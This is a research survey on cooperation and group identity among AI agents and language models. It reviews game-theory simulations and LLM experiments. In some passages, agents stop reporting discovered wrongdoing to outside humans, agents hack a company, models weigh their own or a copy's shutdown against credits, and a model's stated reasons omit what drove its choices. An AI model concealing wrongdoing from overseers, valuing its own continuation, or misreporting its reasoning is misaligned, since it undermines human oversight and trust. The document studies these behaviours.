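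The agents were more willing to make sacrifices. In one scenario, two members of a crew of eight had to leave and die so that the air would last for the other six. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, the air ran out in 2 of 30 runs with six or seven agents still aboard, after most of those chosen by lot refused to go. This is much weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than a soldier's death, because an agent loses nothing by leaving an imaginary crew.

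### What the agents told outsiders

Members who identify with a group may protect it at the expense of outsiders. Zarov and colleagues tested this in three scenarios in which agents discovered wrongdoing and could either take part or report it to humans. None took control from the human committee overseeing them, none joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 percent refused to sign a doctored safety report.

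But in two of the three scenarios, they largely stopped telling anyone outside the group. When they could take control from the committee, every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards at most 7 percent did. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report fell from 77 percent to zero. In the third scenario, the share of agents who reported the doctored document to a regulator fell from 68 percent to under 40 percent, returned to 68 percent at step 190, and ended at 53 percent.

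This could be loyalty, but agents loyal enough to conceal wrongdoing might also be expected to join in sometimes. Zarov and colleagues suggest instead that the agents learned to focus on their own team because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone else. Their experiments can't confirm this, and they didn't test whether an agent trained alone on the same tasks would also stop reporting wrongdoing.

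### Why a shared reward is not team reasoning

The agents in the stag hunt would all have done better if everyone had hunted the stag. At step 180, one agent noted that only four had done so in the previous round, thought it unlikely that six would do so in the next, and chose the hare. It predicted what the others would do and looked for its own best response. A team reasoner would start by asking what all eight should do. It might still choose the hare if it thought too few of the others were reasoning as a team. But agents that knew they were all running on the same weights would have unusually good reason to expect the others to reason as they did.

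The Hi-Lo game shows why a collective reward doesn't solve this problem. Both players already get the same payoff in every outcome, so rewarding each of them with the pair's total only doubles the payoffs.

Sharing weights doesn't solve it either. Suppose two agents run on the same weights and each independently chooses Hi with probability *q*. Each can expect

2*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If training adjusts *q* in small steps, it increases *q* only when a slightly higher *q* gives a higher payoff. The slope of this expression is 6*q* − 2, so the agents learn to choose Hi if *q* starts above 1/3 and Lo if it starts below. At *q* = 0.2, for example, each agent's expected payoff is 0.72. Raising *q* to 0.3 would reduce this to 0.67, because the agents would mismatch more often. They therefore learn to choose Lo even though they share a reward and a set of weights.

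A team reasoner would choose Hi regardless of what the pair had done before. Training can produce agents that choose Hi without reasoning as a team, but only if they start close enough to the right answer or try larger changes.

### Simulating team reasoners

*Choosing to Cooperate* (2020) describes an attempt to put team reasoning into an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules and respond to one another. It builds on Bacharach's idea that the situation determines whether a person asks "what should I do?" or "what should we do?".

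In the model, 100 agents play up to 500 rounds of a public goods game. Each contributes one unit or nothing, and the model triples the pot and divides it equally. Some agents begin as team reasoners, who are certain to contribute, and the others as individualists, who are certain not to. After each round, every agent updates its probability of contributing:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × share of others who contributed.

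The number α determines how quickly agents adapt. Team reasoners rarely stopped contributing when they were in the majority, but soon adapted to the individualists around them when they were in the minority. They ended up noticeably poorer than the individualists only when α was 0.3 or less. The paper presents this as evidence that team reasoning can explain high levels of cooperation without leaving people open to lasting exploitation.

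However, these agents never consider what would be best for the group. The updating rule doesn't include payoffs, and changing the pot's multiplier didn't affect the outcomes. If contributions were halved instead of tripled, the agents would behave the same way, while a team reasoner would see that "we" should stop contributing. We therefore learn more from the simulation about conformity than about team reasoning.

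It also makes free riders unusually easy to convert, because individualists start contributing when they see others do so. If 10 percent of the agents instead never contributed, and α = 0.5, the others' probability of contributing would shrink by about 5 percent each round, reaching about 8 percent after 50 rounds. Real team reasoners might do better, since they could decide that contributing was still worthwhile for the group despite a few free riders.

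### Simulating commitment to a group

*The Role of Social Identity* (2023) uses another agent-based model to examine how strongly people's commitment to a group affects cooperation when they can leave. Agents live on a grid, and each forms groups with its neighbours. They can contribute to a common pot in each group or take a share without contributing. At the start, 30 percent contribute.

All agents face the same level of pressure. An agent is threatened if it ends a round at or below this level, and a group is threatened if its members' average is at or below it. When a free rider is doing well in a struggling group, it starts contributing if it is highly committed and sees that another member is threatened. If it has little commitment, it leaves.

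The researchers simulated 10,000 combinations of the level of pressure and the benefit from contributing. The table shows the percentage of these combinations in which more than 90 percent of agents ended up contributing.

| | No social identity | Low commitment | High commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sparse population** | 1.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| **Dense population** | 0.03% | 0% | 44.7% |

High commitment helped cooperation in both populations, but low commitment helped only in the sparse one. Free riders with low commitment abandoned struggling groups and often ended up alone or with a single neighbour. The model doesn't apply its social identity rules to groups that small, and its ordinary rules made agents under pressure switch to contributing. In the dense population, contributors more often did badly in groups that were otherwise secure, and they copied the free riders to fit in.

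Commitment can also make a group less cooperative, because committed agents tend to adopt whatever behaviour is most common in their group. In the dense population, fewer than 10 percent of agents contributed in 7.3 percent of the combinations when commitment was high, compared with 4.7 percent of the combinations when agents had no social identity.

The researchers based these responses on findings from social psychology and programmed them directly into the agents. They gave every agent in a population the same level of commitment. Their results show what might happen if everyone were committed to their groups, but not whether committed agents could do as well as uncommitted ones in a mixed population.

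### Who belongs to the group

An agent that identifies with everyone is easy to exploit. Suppose part of a population has an elastic self with *g* above 1/2 and treats everyone as being at distance 1, while the rest are selfish. If they meet at random and play the standing Prisoner's Dilemma once, the agents that identify with others always cooperate and the selfish ones always defect. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so the selfish agents do better on average and will take over if more successful strategies spread. Srinivasa and Deshmukh leave open whether agents who don't identify with others could invade a population of agents who do, but in this simple case they could.

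Agents can protect themselves by changing whom they identify with. Similarly, the Bayesian Reciprocator weights another player's payoff by the probability that the other shares its values. This probability plays the same role as *g*ᵈ, so repeated defection has the same effect as increasing a player's distance. Srinivasa and Deshmukh also ask whether bad experiences should reduce an agent's identification with others, but they don't specify a rule.

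In Avalon-M1, the chief executive decides whom to hire, but the researchers set the reward to cover the whole team and nobody outside it. Tilbury and Hoey (2022), in *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas*, propose letting agents choose their own teams. Their plan uses the Clean Up game, in which players pick apples that grow well only if someone cleans the river. Some agents are better at cleaning and others at picking. They can join, switch or leave teams, and teammates share all their rewards equally. A cleaner could then spend all its time at the river and still receive a share of the apples.

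Tilbury and Hoey expected mixed teams to do best, but they had no results yet and weren't sure that agents could learn to form them. Their doubt is reasonable, because a clean river helps every picker, including those outside the cleaner's team. A selfish picker who stays outside gets this benefit and keeps all her apples, so she would rather other pickers supported the cleaner. If every picker reasons this way, nobody shares with the cleaner, who then has to leave the river and pick apples too. Sharing rewards removes the conflict between teammates, but agents face a similar dilemma when they decide whether to join a team.

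### When several agents count as one

We often say that a company wants to expand or that a country wants cheaper oil, even though their members want many different things. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test of when it makes sense to say this. A group counts as a single agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one agent pursuing a goal, even after we change its circumstances.

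The test compares a detailed model of the group's members with a simpler model that treats the group as a single agent. We change something in the detailed model, such as one member's preferences, work out what everyone does, and summarise the result for the group. We should get the same result if we translate the change into the simpler model and work out what the single agent would do.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a common kind of reinforcement learning system that has two parts. An "actor" chooses whatever action a "critic" rates most highly, while the critic tries to predict the reward from each action accurately. Neither part tries to maximise the reward. The researchers prove that, in a simple version with a single decision, the two together behave like one agent that tries to maximise it.

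Without further conditions, almost anything would count as an agent. A stone, for example, behaves like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of acting changes with its circumstances. They also prove that a group can be a non-trivial agent only if at least one of its members adjusts its way of acting to changes elsewhere in the system, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends.

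Groups can also resemble a single agent to different degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed how much individual citizens valued pollution and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with always predicting the original levels, this reduced the error by 88.6 percent when the median vote decided the outcome, and by 95 percent under a system designed to make people report honestly how much they value each outcome. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, treating the country as an agent made the predictions 9.3 percent worse.

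The citizens in this simulation cared only about their own costs and benefits, so a group can behave much like a single agent even if none of its members identify with it. Because the test concerns behaviour, we can't use it alone to establish group identity.

Imagining two players as a single agent can still help to separate the two explanations of cooperation if we change the game in the right way. Suppose two players have cooperated throughout a long Prisoner's Dilemma with the standing payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9. We might predict their behaviour by imagining a single agent that controls both players and wants the highest total payoff. If we lower the continuation probability to 0.4, that agent would still have both players cooperate. Two team reasoners who aimed at the highest total and trusted each other to do the same would also cooperate, but two selfish players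 using grim trigger would have reason to defect. If we only varied the probability between 0.6 and 0.9, both pairs could go on cooperating and we couldn't tell them apart.

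## Tests of why language models cooperate

Developers train large language models (LLMs) to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems, not to be selfish or to identify with a group. Researchers therefore have to infer why models cooperate from their choices, as they do with people. This is easier with models in some ways, because researchers can ask the same question hundreds of times, change a single word, or tell a model that its partner is a copy of itself. But they can't pay a model, and it may just do what the experimenter seems to want.

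### Giving and reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer at once with models that write out their reasoning first. In the paper's one-shot public goods game, four players each gave everything or nothing, and the pot was doubled. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| | Reasons first? | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
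|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI GPT-4o** | No | 96% | 95% |
| **OpenAI o1** | Yes | 20% | 16% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | No | 100% | 96% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | Yes | 2% | 3% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | No | 23% | 3% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Yes | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o also cooperated less when Li and Shirado made it reason in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its self-interest, so the steps may have made it more likely to keep its money. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 avoids this problem, but those models may also differ in ways other than whether they reason.

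Each point given returned only half a point to the giver. A model that gives almost every time but stops once it works through the payoffs looks more like one of Burton-Chellew's confused learners than a loyal group member. Still, o1 was not simply selfish, since in ten-round games it cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o. GPT-4o cooperated less when it played with o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but four copies of o1 averaged only 740 points each, compared with 3,932 for four copies of GPT-4o.

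*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) examined public goods games in which models could pay to punish each other. Groups that cooperated successfully tended to reason about the common good, while those that failed tended to reason about their own payoffs.

Most newer models defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if their instructions favour it. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers had told the models to maximise their own points, so this result shows that the models understood the game and followed instructions, not that they are selfish.

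### Four ways to test a motive

In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some appeared to sacrifice their own chance of completing their task in order to help the others. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that several motives could explain this. The agents may have cared about the group's success for its own sake, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained them. Training with a collective reward, for example, might encourage this. Or each agent may have helped because the others shared its goals. An agent with this second motive should stop helping when its goals conflict with those of the others, while an agent that cares about the group should continue.

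Perrault and Wilder set out the possible motives in a causal diagram, where an arrow from one box to another means that the first can affect the second. A model's choice depends on two kinds of utility:

- Self-regarding utility comes from direct benefits, such as earning credits, and from instrumental benefits, such as a favour in return or a richer ally with the same goals.
- Other-regarding utility comes from valuing another model's welfare for its own sake.

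The model's beliefs about its partner affect both the instrumental benefits it expects and how much it cares about the partner. Enlightened self-interest motivates cooperation through instrumental benefits, while group identity, at least as payoff transformation, does so through other-regarding utility that depends on who the partner is. The diagram does not show team reasoning separately.

A model that gives up credits for another could have either motive. Perrault and Wilder propose four ways to tell them apart:

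1. **Change how much cooperating could pay.** For example, tell the model that future partners will see its choices. If it becomes more generous, it was probably hoping for a return. If it doesn't, this kind of return is probably not its motive, though another kind could be.
2. **Use a reward that is of little use for returning favours.** If a model makes a sacrifice to give its partner such a reward in a single meeting, it more likely cares about the partner. If it doesn't, it may only doubt that the partner wants the reward.
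3. **Change only how close the partner seems.** If the model's behaviour changes although the instrumental benefits are the same, it must care more about some partners than others. If its behaviour stays the same, we learn nothing, because it may care about both equally or about neither.
4. **Change the partner in a way that should affect the instrumental benefits.** If the model's behaviour doesn't change, instrumental benefits probably aren't its motive, unless a change in how much it cares happens to cancel them out. If its behaviour does change, either motive could be responsible. A partner with similar goals, for instance, is more useful as an ally but may also be easier to care about.

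The first test resembles Yamagishi's experiments in which only one player knew that both belonged to the same group. Each test relies on the assumption that a change affects only what the researcher intends, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several tests.

### Credits, upkeep and shutdown

Perrault and Wilder told models that they were on a platform where they earned credits by completing tasks. Each model paid 10 credits per round for its computing costs, and the platform permanently shut down any model whose balance fell below zero. A credit was worth about a dollar, and models could spend spare credits on whatever they liked. In each question, the model chose between two packages of tasks, which determined what it and its partner would do and earn.

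In one set of questions, a model chose between giving its partner 40 credits and taking some number of credits for itself. The researchers varied that number to estimate the model's exchange rate, which is how many of its own credits it valued as much as one credit for its partner. In the standing Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, so a model with an exchange rate above 1/2 would cooperate.

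In other questions, the model or its partner could be shut down. A model with 9 credits could earn 1 more, just enough to pay for the round, or earn nothing and be shut down while its partner received 10,000. In the reverse case, the partner had 9 credits, and the model could let the partner earn the credit it needed or take 100 credits for itself and let the partner be shut down.

The second test used the models' preferences between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, preferred labelling data to tutoring and would give up some credits to do it. The model could take on one or two tutoring tasks so that its partner would get two or four labelling tasks, with no effect on either model's pay.

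The researchers described the partner in seven ways. In two, they said it had the same weights and context window (the text a model can see) as the model, and changed only whether they called it the model's "continuation" or a "fork" of the model. In the other five, the partner had a different history, different weights or both. In some of these, it also had similar goals, similar capabilities or a habit of spending its spare credits on video games.

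### What the three models did

When its choices were private, GPT-5.6 Sol had an exchange rate of 1 for its continuation, its fork and a model with similar goals, and a lower rate for other partners. Sol often accepted being shut down so that its continuation would get 10,000 credits, but almost never for any other partner, including the fork. It also gave up preferred tasks for its continuation about half the time, and less often for the other partners.

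In the third test, Sol treated its continuation and its fork differently. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that Sol cares more about partners that seem closer to it. But Sol may have regarded the continuation as its own future. If so, giving it credits would be self-interest, like the farmer giving up her Saturday to have a sound roof next year. Sol also often let its continuation be shut down for 100 credits, as if only their combined total mattered. We can't tell from the experiment whether Sol cared about another model or considered both models to be itself.

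Neither interpretation explains why Sol often let a model with similar capabilities be shut down for 100 credits but did this to most other partners less than half the time.

When its choices were public, Sol gave its partners more credits and preferred tasks, which suggests it was partly seeking a return. It was no more willing to be shut down for them, which makes sense because it could not benefit from a good reputation afterward. But it was also no less willing to let them be shut down, which could have harmed its reputation.

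GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, behaved similarly. It showed some concern for the survival of every kind of partner, about equally in public and in private, but gave less similar partners more credits and preferred tasks when its choices were public.

Claude Fable 5.1, made by Anthropic, had an exchange rate of about 1 for nearly every partner. It accepted being shut down for others, refused to let them be shut down, and nearly always gave up its preferred mix of tasks to improve theirs. The main exception was the model that played video games, which it was more willing to let be shut down. Making its choices public had little effect, so it probably wasn't seeking a good reputation. But since it treated nearly everyone alike, its behaviour looks more like general altruism, or a trained habit of helping, than loyalty to a group. One estimate is based on very few answers, because Fable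 refused to answer 43 of the 48 times it was asked, with its choices public, about giving up its own survival for its continuation.

Perrault and Wilder also told the models that they were in a simulated evaluation used for training, and that each model's reward was the credits it earned, averaged over many runs. This gives copies a selfish reason to help each other. Suppose each copy can take 20 credits or give another copy 40. Each gets 20 if they all take and 40 if they all give. A model that expects its copies to choose as it does should therefore give, much as identical programs cooperate in a program equilibrium.

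Fable began to value credits for its continuation or fork more than credits for other models, as we would expect if it was reasoning about copies. Sol and GLM instead became less cooperative with almost everyone, perhaps because they took the description of the reward as an instruction to earn as much as possible for themselves.

### Whether stated reasons matched behaviour

Perrault and Wilder checked whether the changes in behaviour came mainly from answers that mentioned the relevant reason, such as reputation when choices were public. This was usually true for GLM, whose full reasoning they could read. However, GLM also treated the video-game-playing model differently when allocating preferred tasks, and its reasoning didn't clearly attribute this to the video games.

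For the other two models, the researchers could read only a short explanation and any summary the company provided of the model's reasoning. For Fable, these usually reflected the changes in its behaviour, but for Sol, they hardly mentioned the relevant reason or left it out in several cases. We can't tell whether Sol's full reasoning mentioned it. Sol itself classified all the answers. The researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with Sol on 90 percent.

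### What limits these results

The models consistently preferred more credits to fewer, but credits were only part of a role they had been asked to play. A model that accepts being shut down in this setting loses nothing that we know it values, so its choice is weak evidence that it would make a real sacrifice. The task preferences are more convincing because the models showed them in their own choices, but they only chose tasks and did not perform them. Sol may have been less sure that a very different model would prefer labelling data, which could explain why it gave up fewer labelling tasks for such models.

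Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in the description of the situation can greatly change what current models do. Their descriptions of the continuation and the fork were also contradictory when choices were private. The models read that these partners shared their context, including the present choice, but would not see the question or the answer. Both descriptions contained the same contradiction, so it can't easily explain why Sol treated the two partners differently.

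The models may also have behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. GLM mentioned that it might be in a test in 19 percent of its answers when its choices were private and in 27 percent when they were public. For Fable, the figures were 4 and 5 percent. Even when the researchers told the models that they were being evaluated, only 46 percent of GLM's answers and 29 percent of Fable's mentioned it. Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 answers across all conditions. A model can know that it is being tested without saying so, so this awareness could be much more common than these figures suggest. Perrault and Wilder mainly offer their experiment as a method for studying future models, which they expect to have more stable motives.

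### Group labels

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) applies Tajfel's minimal-group task to agents built on language models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) argues that such experiments exaggerate the effect of group labels because the agents lose nothing by giving.

Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies, usually of eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. Some agents divided ten points between an insider and an outsider, while others could also keep points. Chen measured favouritism by subtracting the outsider's points from the insider's. In further tests, where agents could keep points, Chen wrote the history of earlier rounds to control what the agents had seen.

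| | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving is costly | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

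Labels alone had much less effect when the agents had to give from their own points. The agents' behaviour depended far more on what they had seen other members do. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, split its points evenly in 590 of 592 answers when it formed its own history with other agents, but favoured insiders when shown a history in which each group had favoured itself. Chen concludes that the agents conform to their group's behaviour and have no lasting loyalty to the group.

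This is good evidence against a fixed preference for insiders. But conformity isn't the only explanation, because an agent whose own group favours outsiders also receives less from insiders and may be giving them less in return. In another test, the insider had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the insider.

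What agents said about their group also didn't always match what they did. After Chen moved agents to a new group, Terra and two other models usually said they still preferred the old one, but they gave more to strangers from the new group than to those from the old one.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used a more realistic label, telling agents in mixed groups which model family they and the others belonged to. It reports that such labels can reduce cooperation.

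### Playing with a copy

If models were loyal to their own kind, we would expect them to give more to a copy of themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing a 20-round public goods game either with "another AI agent" or with themselves. In the first two experiments, their partner was actually a different model.

The models don't seem to be consistently loyal to copies of themselves, since whether they gave a supposed copy more or less than another AI agent depended on their instructions. When the instructions told both players to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave its supposed copy an average of 2.3 fewer points out of 10. When both were told to maximise their own payoffs, it gave the copy 3.0 more. In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who their partner was, and no longer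 asked for reasons. The first difference then shrank to 0.5 and the second to 0.1. When four real copies played together in the third experiment, the effects varied again, and only 7 of 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

Kundu and colleagues tested a selfish reason to cooperate with a similar partner. They told models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs. If *b* is the chance that the other player will cooperate if you do, and the other player otherwise defects, cooperating earns you 2*b* on average in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection earns you 1, so on this reasoning cooperating is better when *b* is above 1/2.

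Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Many philosophers reject this reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma because your choice doesn't cause the other player's, so defecting still gets you a better result whatever they do.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. Cooperation became universal between 60 and 80 percent. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned their own payoff and the idea that similar players would reach the same decision, but rarely the total payoff. When the researchers added 3 to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperated, the threshold fell to 1/5, and three of the models they retested cooperated at much lower levels of similarity. This is strong evidence that these models were calculating their own gain, as instructed.

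Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity and not at all at 100 percent. Some models also cooperated when the researchers told them the similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score doesn't help predict what the other player will do, so a selfish player should ignore it. The models may have been responding to the word "similar" itself, much as people respond to a meaningless group label.

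### When people play with machines

People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents built on language models could remove it. The 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a partner before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and got a new partner each round. They knew whether they were playing with people or machines.

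Each agent had one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help their human partner, selfish agents looked after themselves, and fair agents balanced their own interests with the pair's while slightly favouring themselves. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and almost a full standard deviation less with selfish ones.

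Fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, while cooperative agents always kept their promises. People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This doesn't prove that broken promises increased cooperation, because the agents also differed in other ways, including what they said.

A selfish player would defect against every kind of agent, since she wouldn't meet the same one again. People rated both fair and cooperative agents as more likeable and trustworthy than human partners, so neither liking nor trust explains the difference between the two kinds of agent. People who usually do what they expect their partner to do should also have cooperated most with the cooperative agents.

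Wang and colleagues think fair agents created a norm of cooperation. People who played with fair agents expected more cooperation from other participants than people in any other condition did, and these expectations were the best predictor of whether someone cooperated. But participants reported their expectations after playing, so they may have partly assumed that others had behaved as they had.

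Group identity could explain the machine penalty if people see machines as outsiders, but it doesn't easily explain why a fair machine would seem more like "one of us" than a cooperative one. To test this explanation, researchers would need to vary whether people and machines belong to the same team while keeping the machines' behaviour the same.
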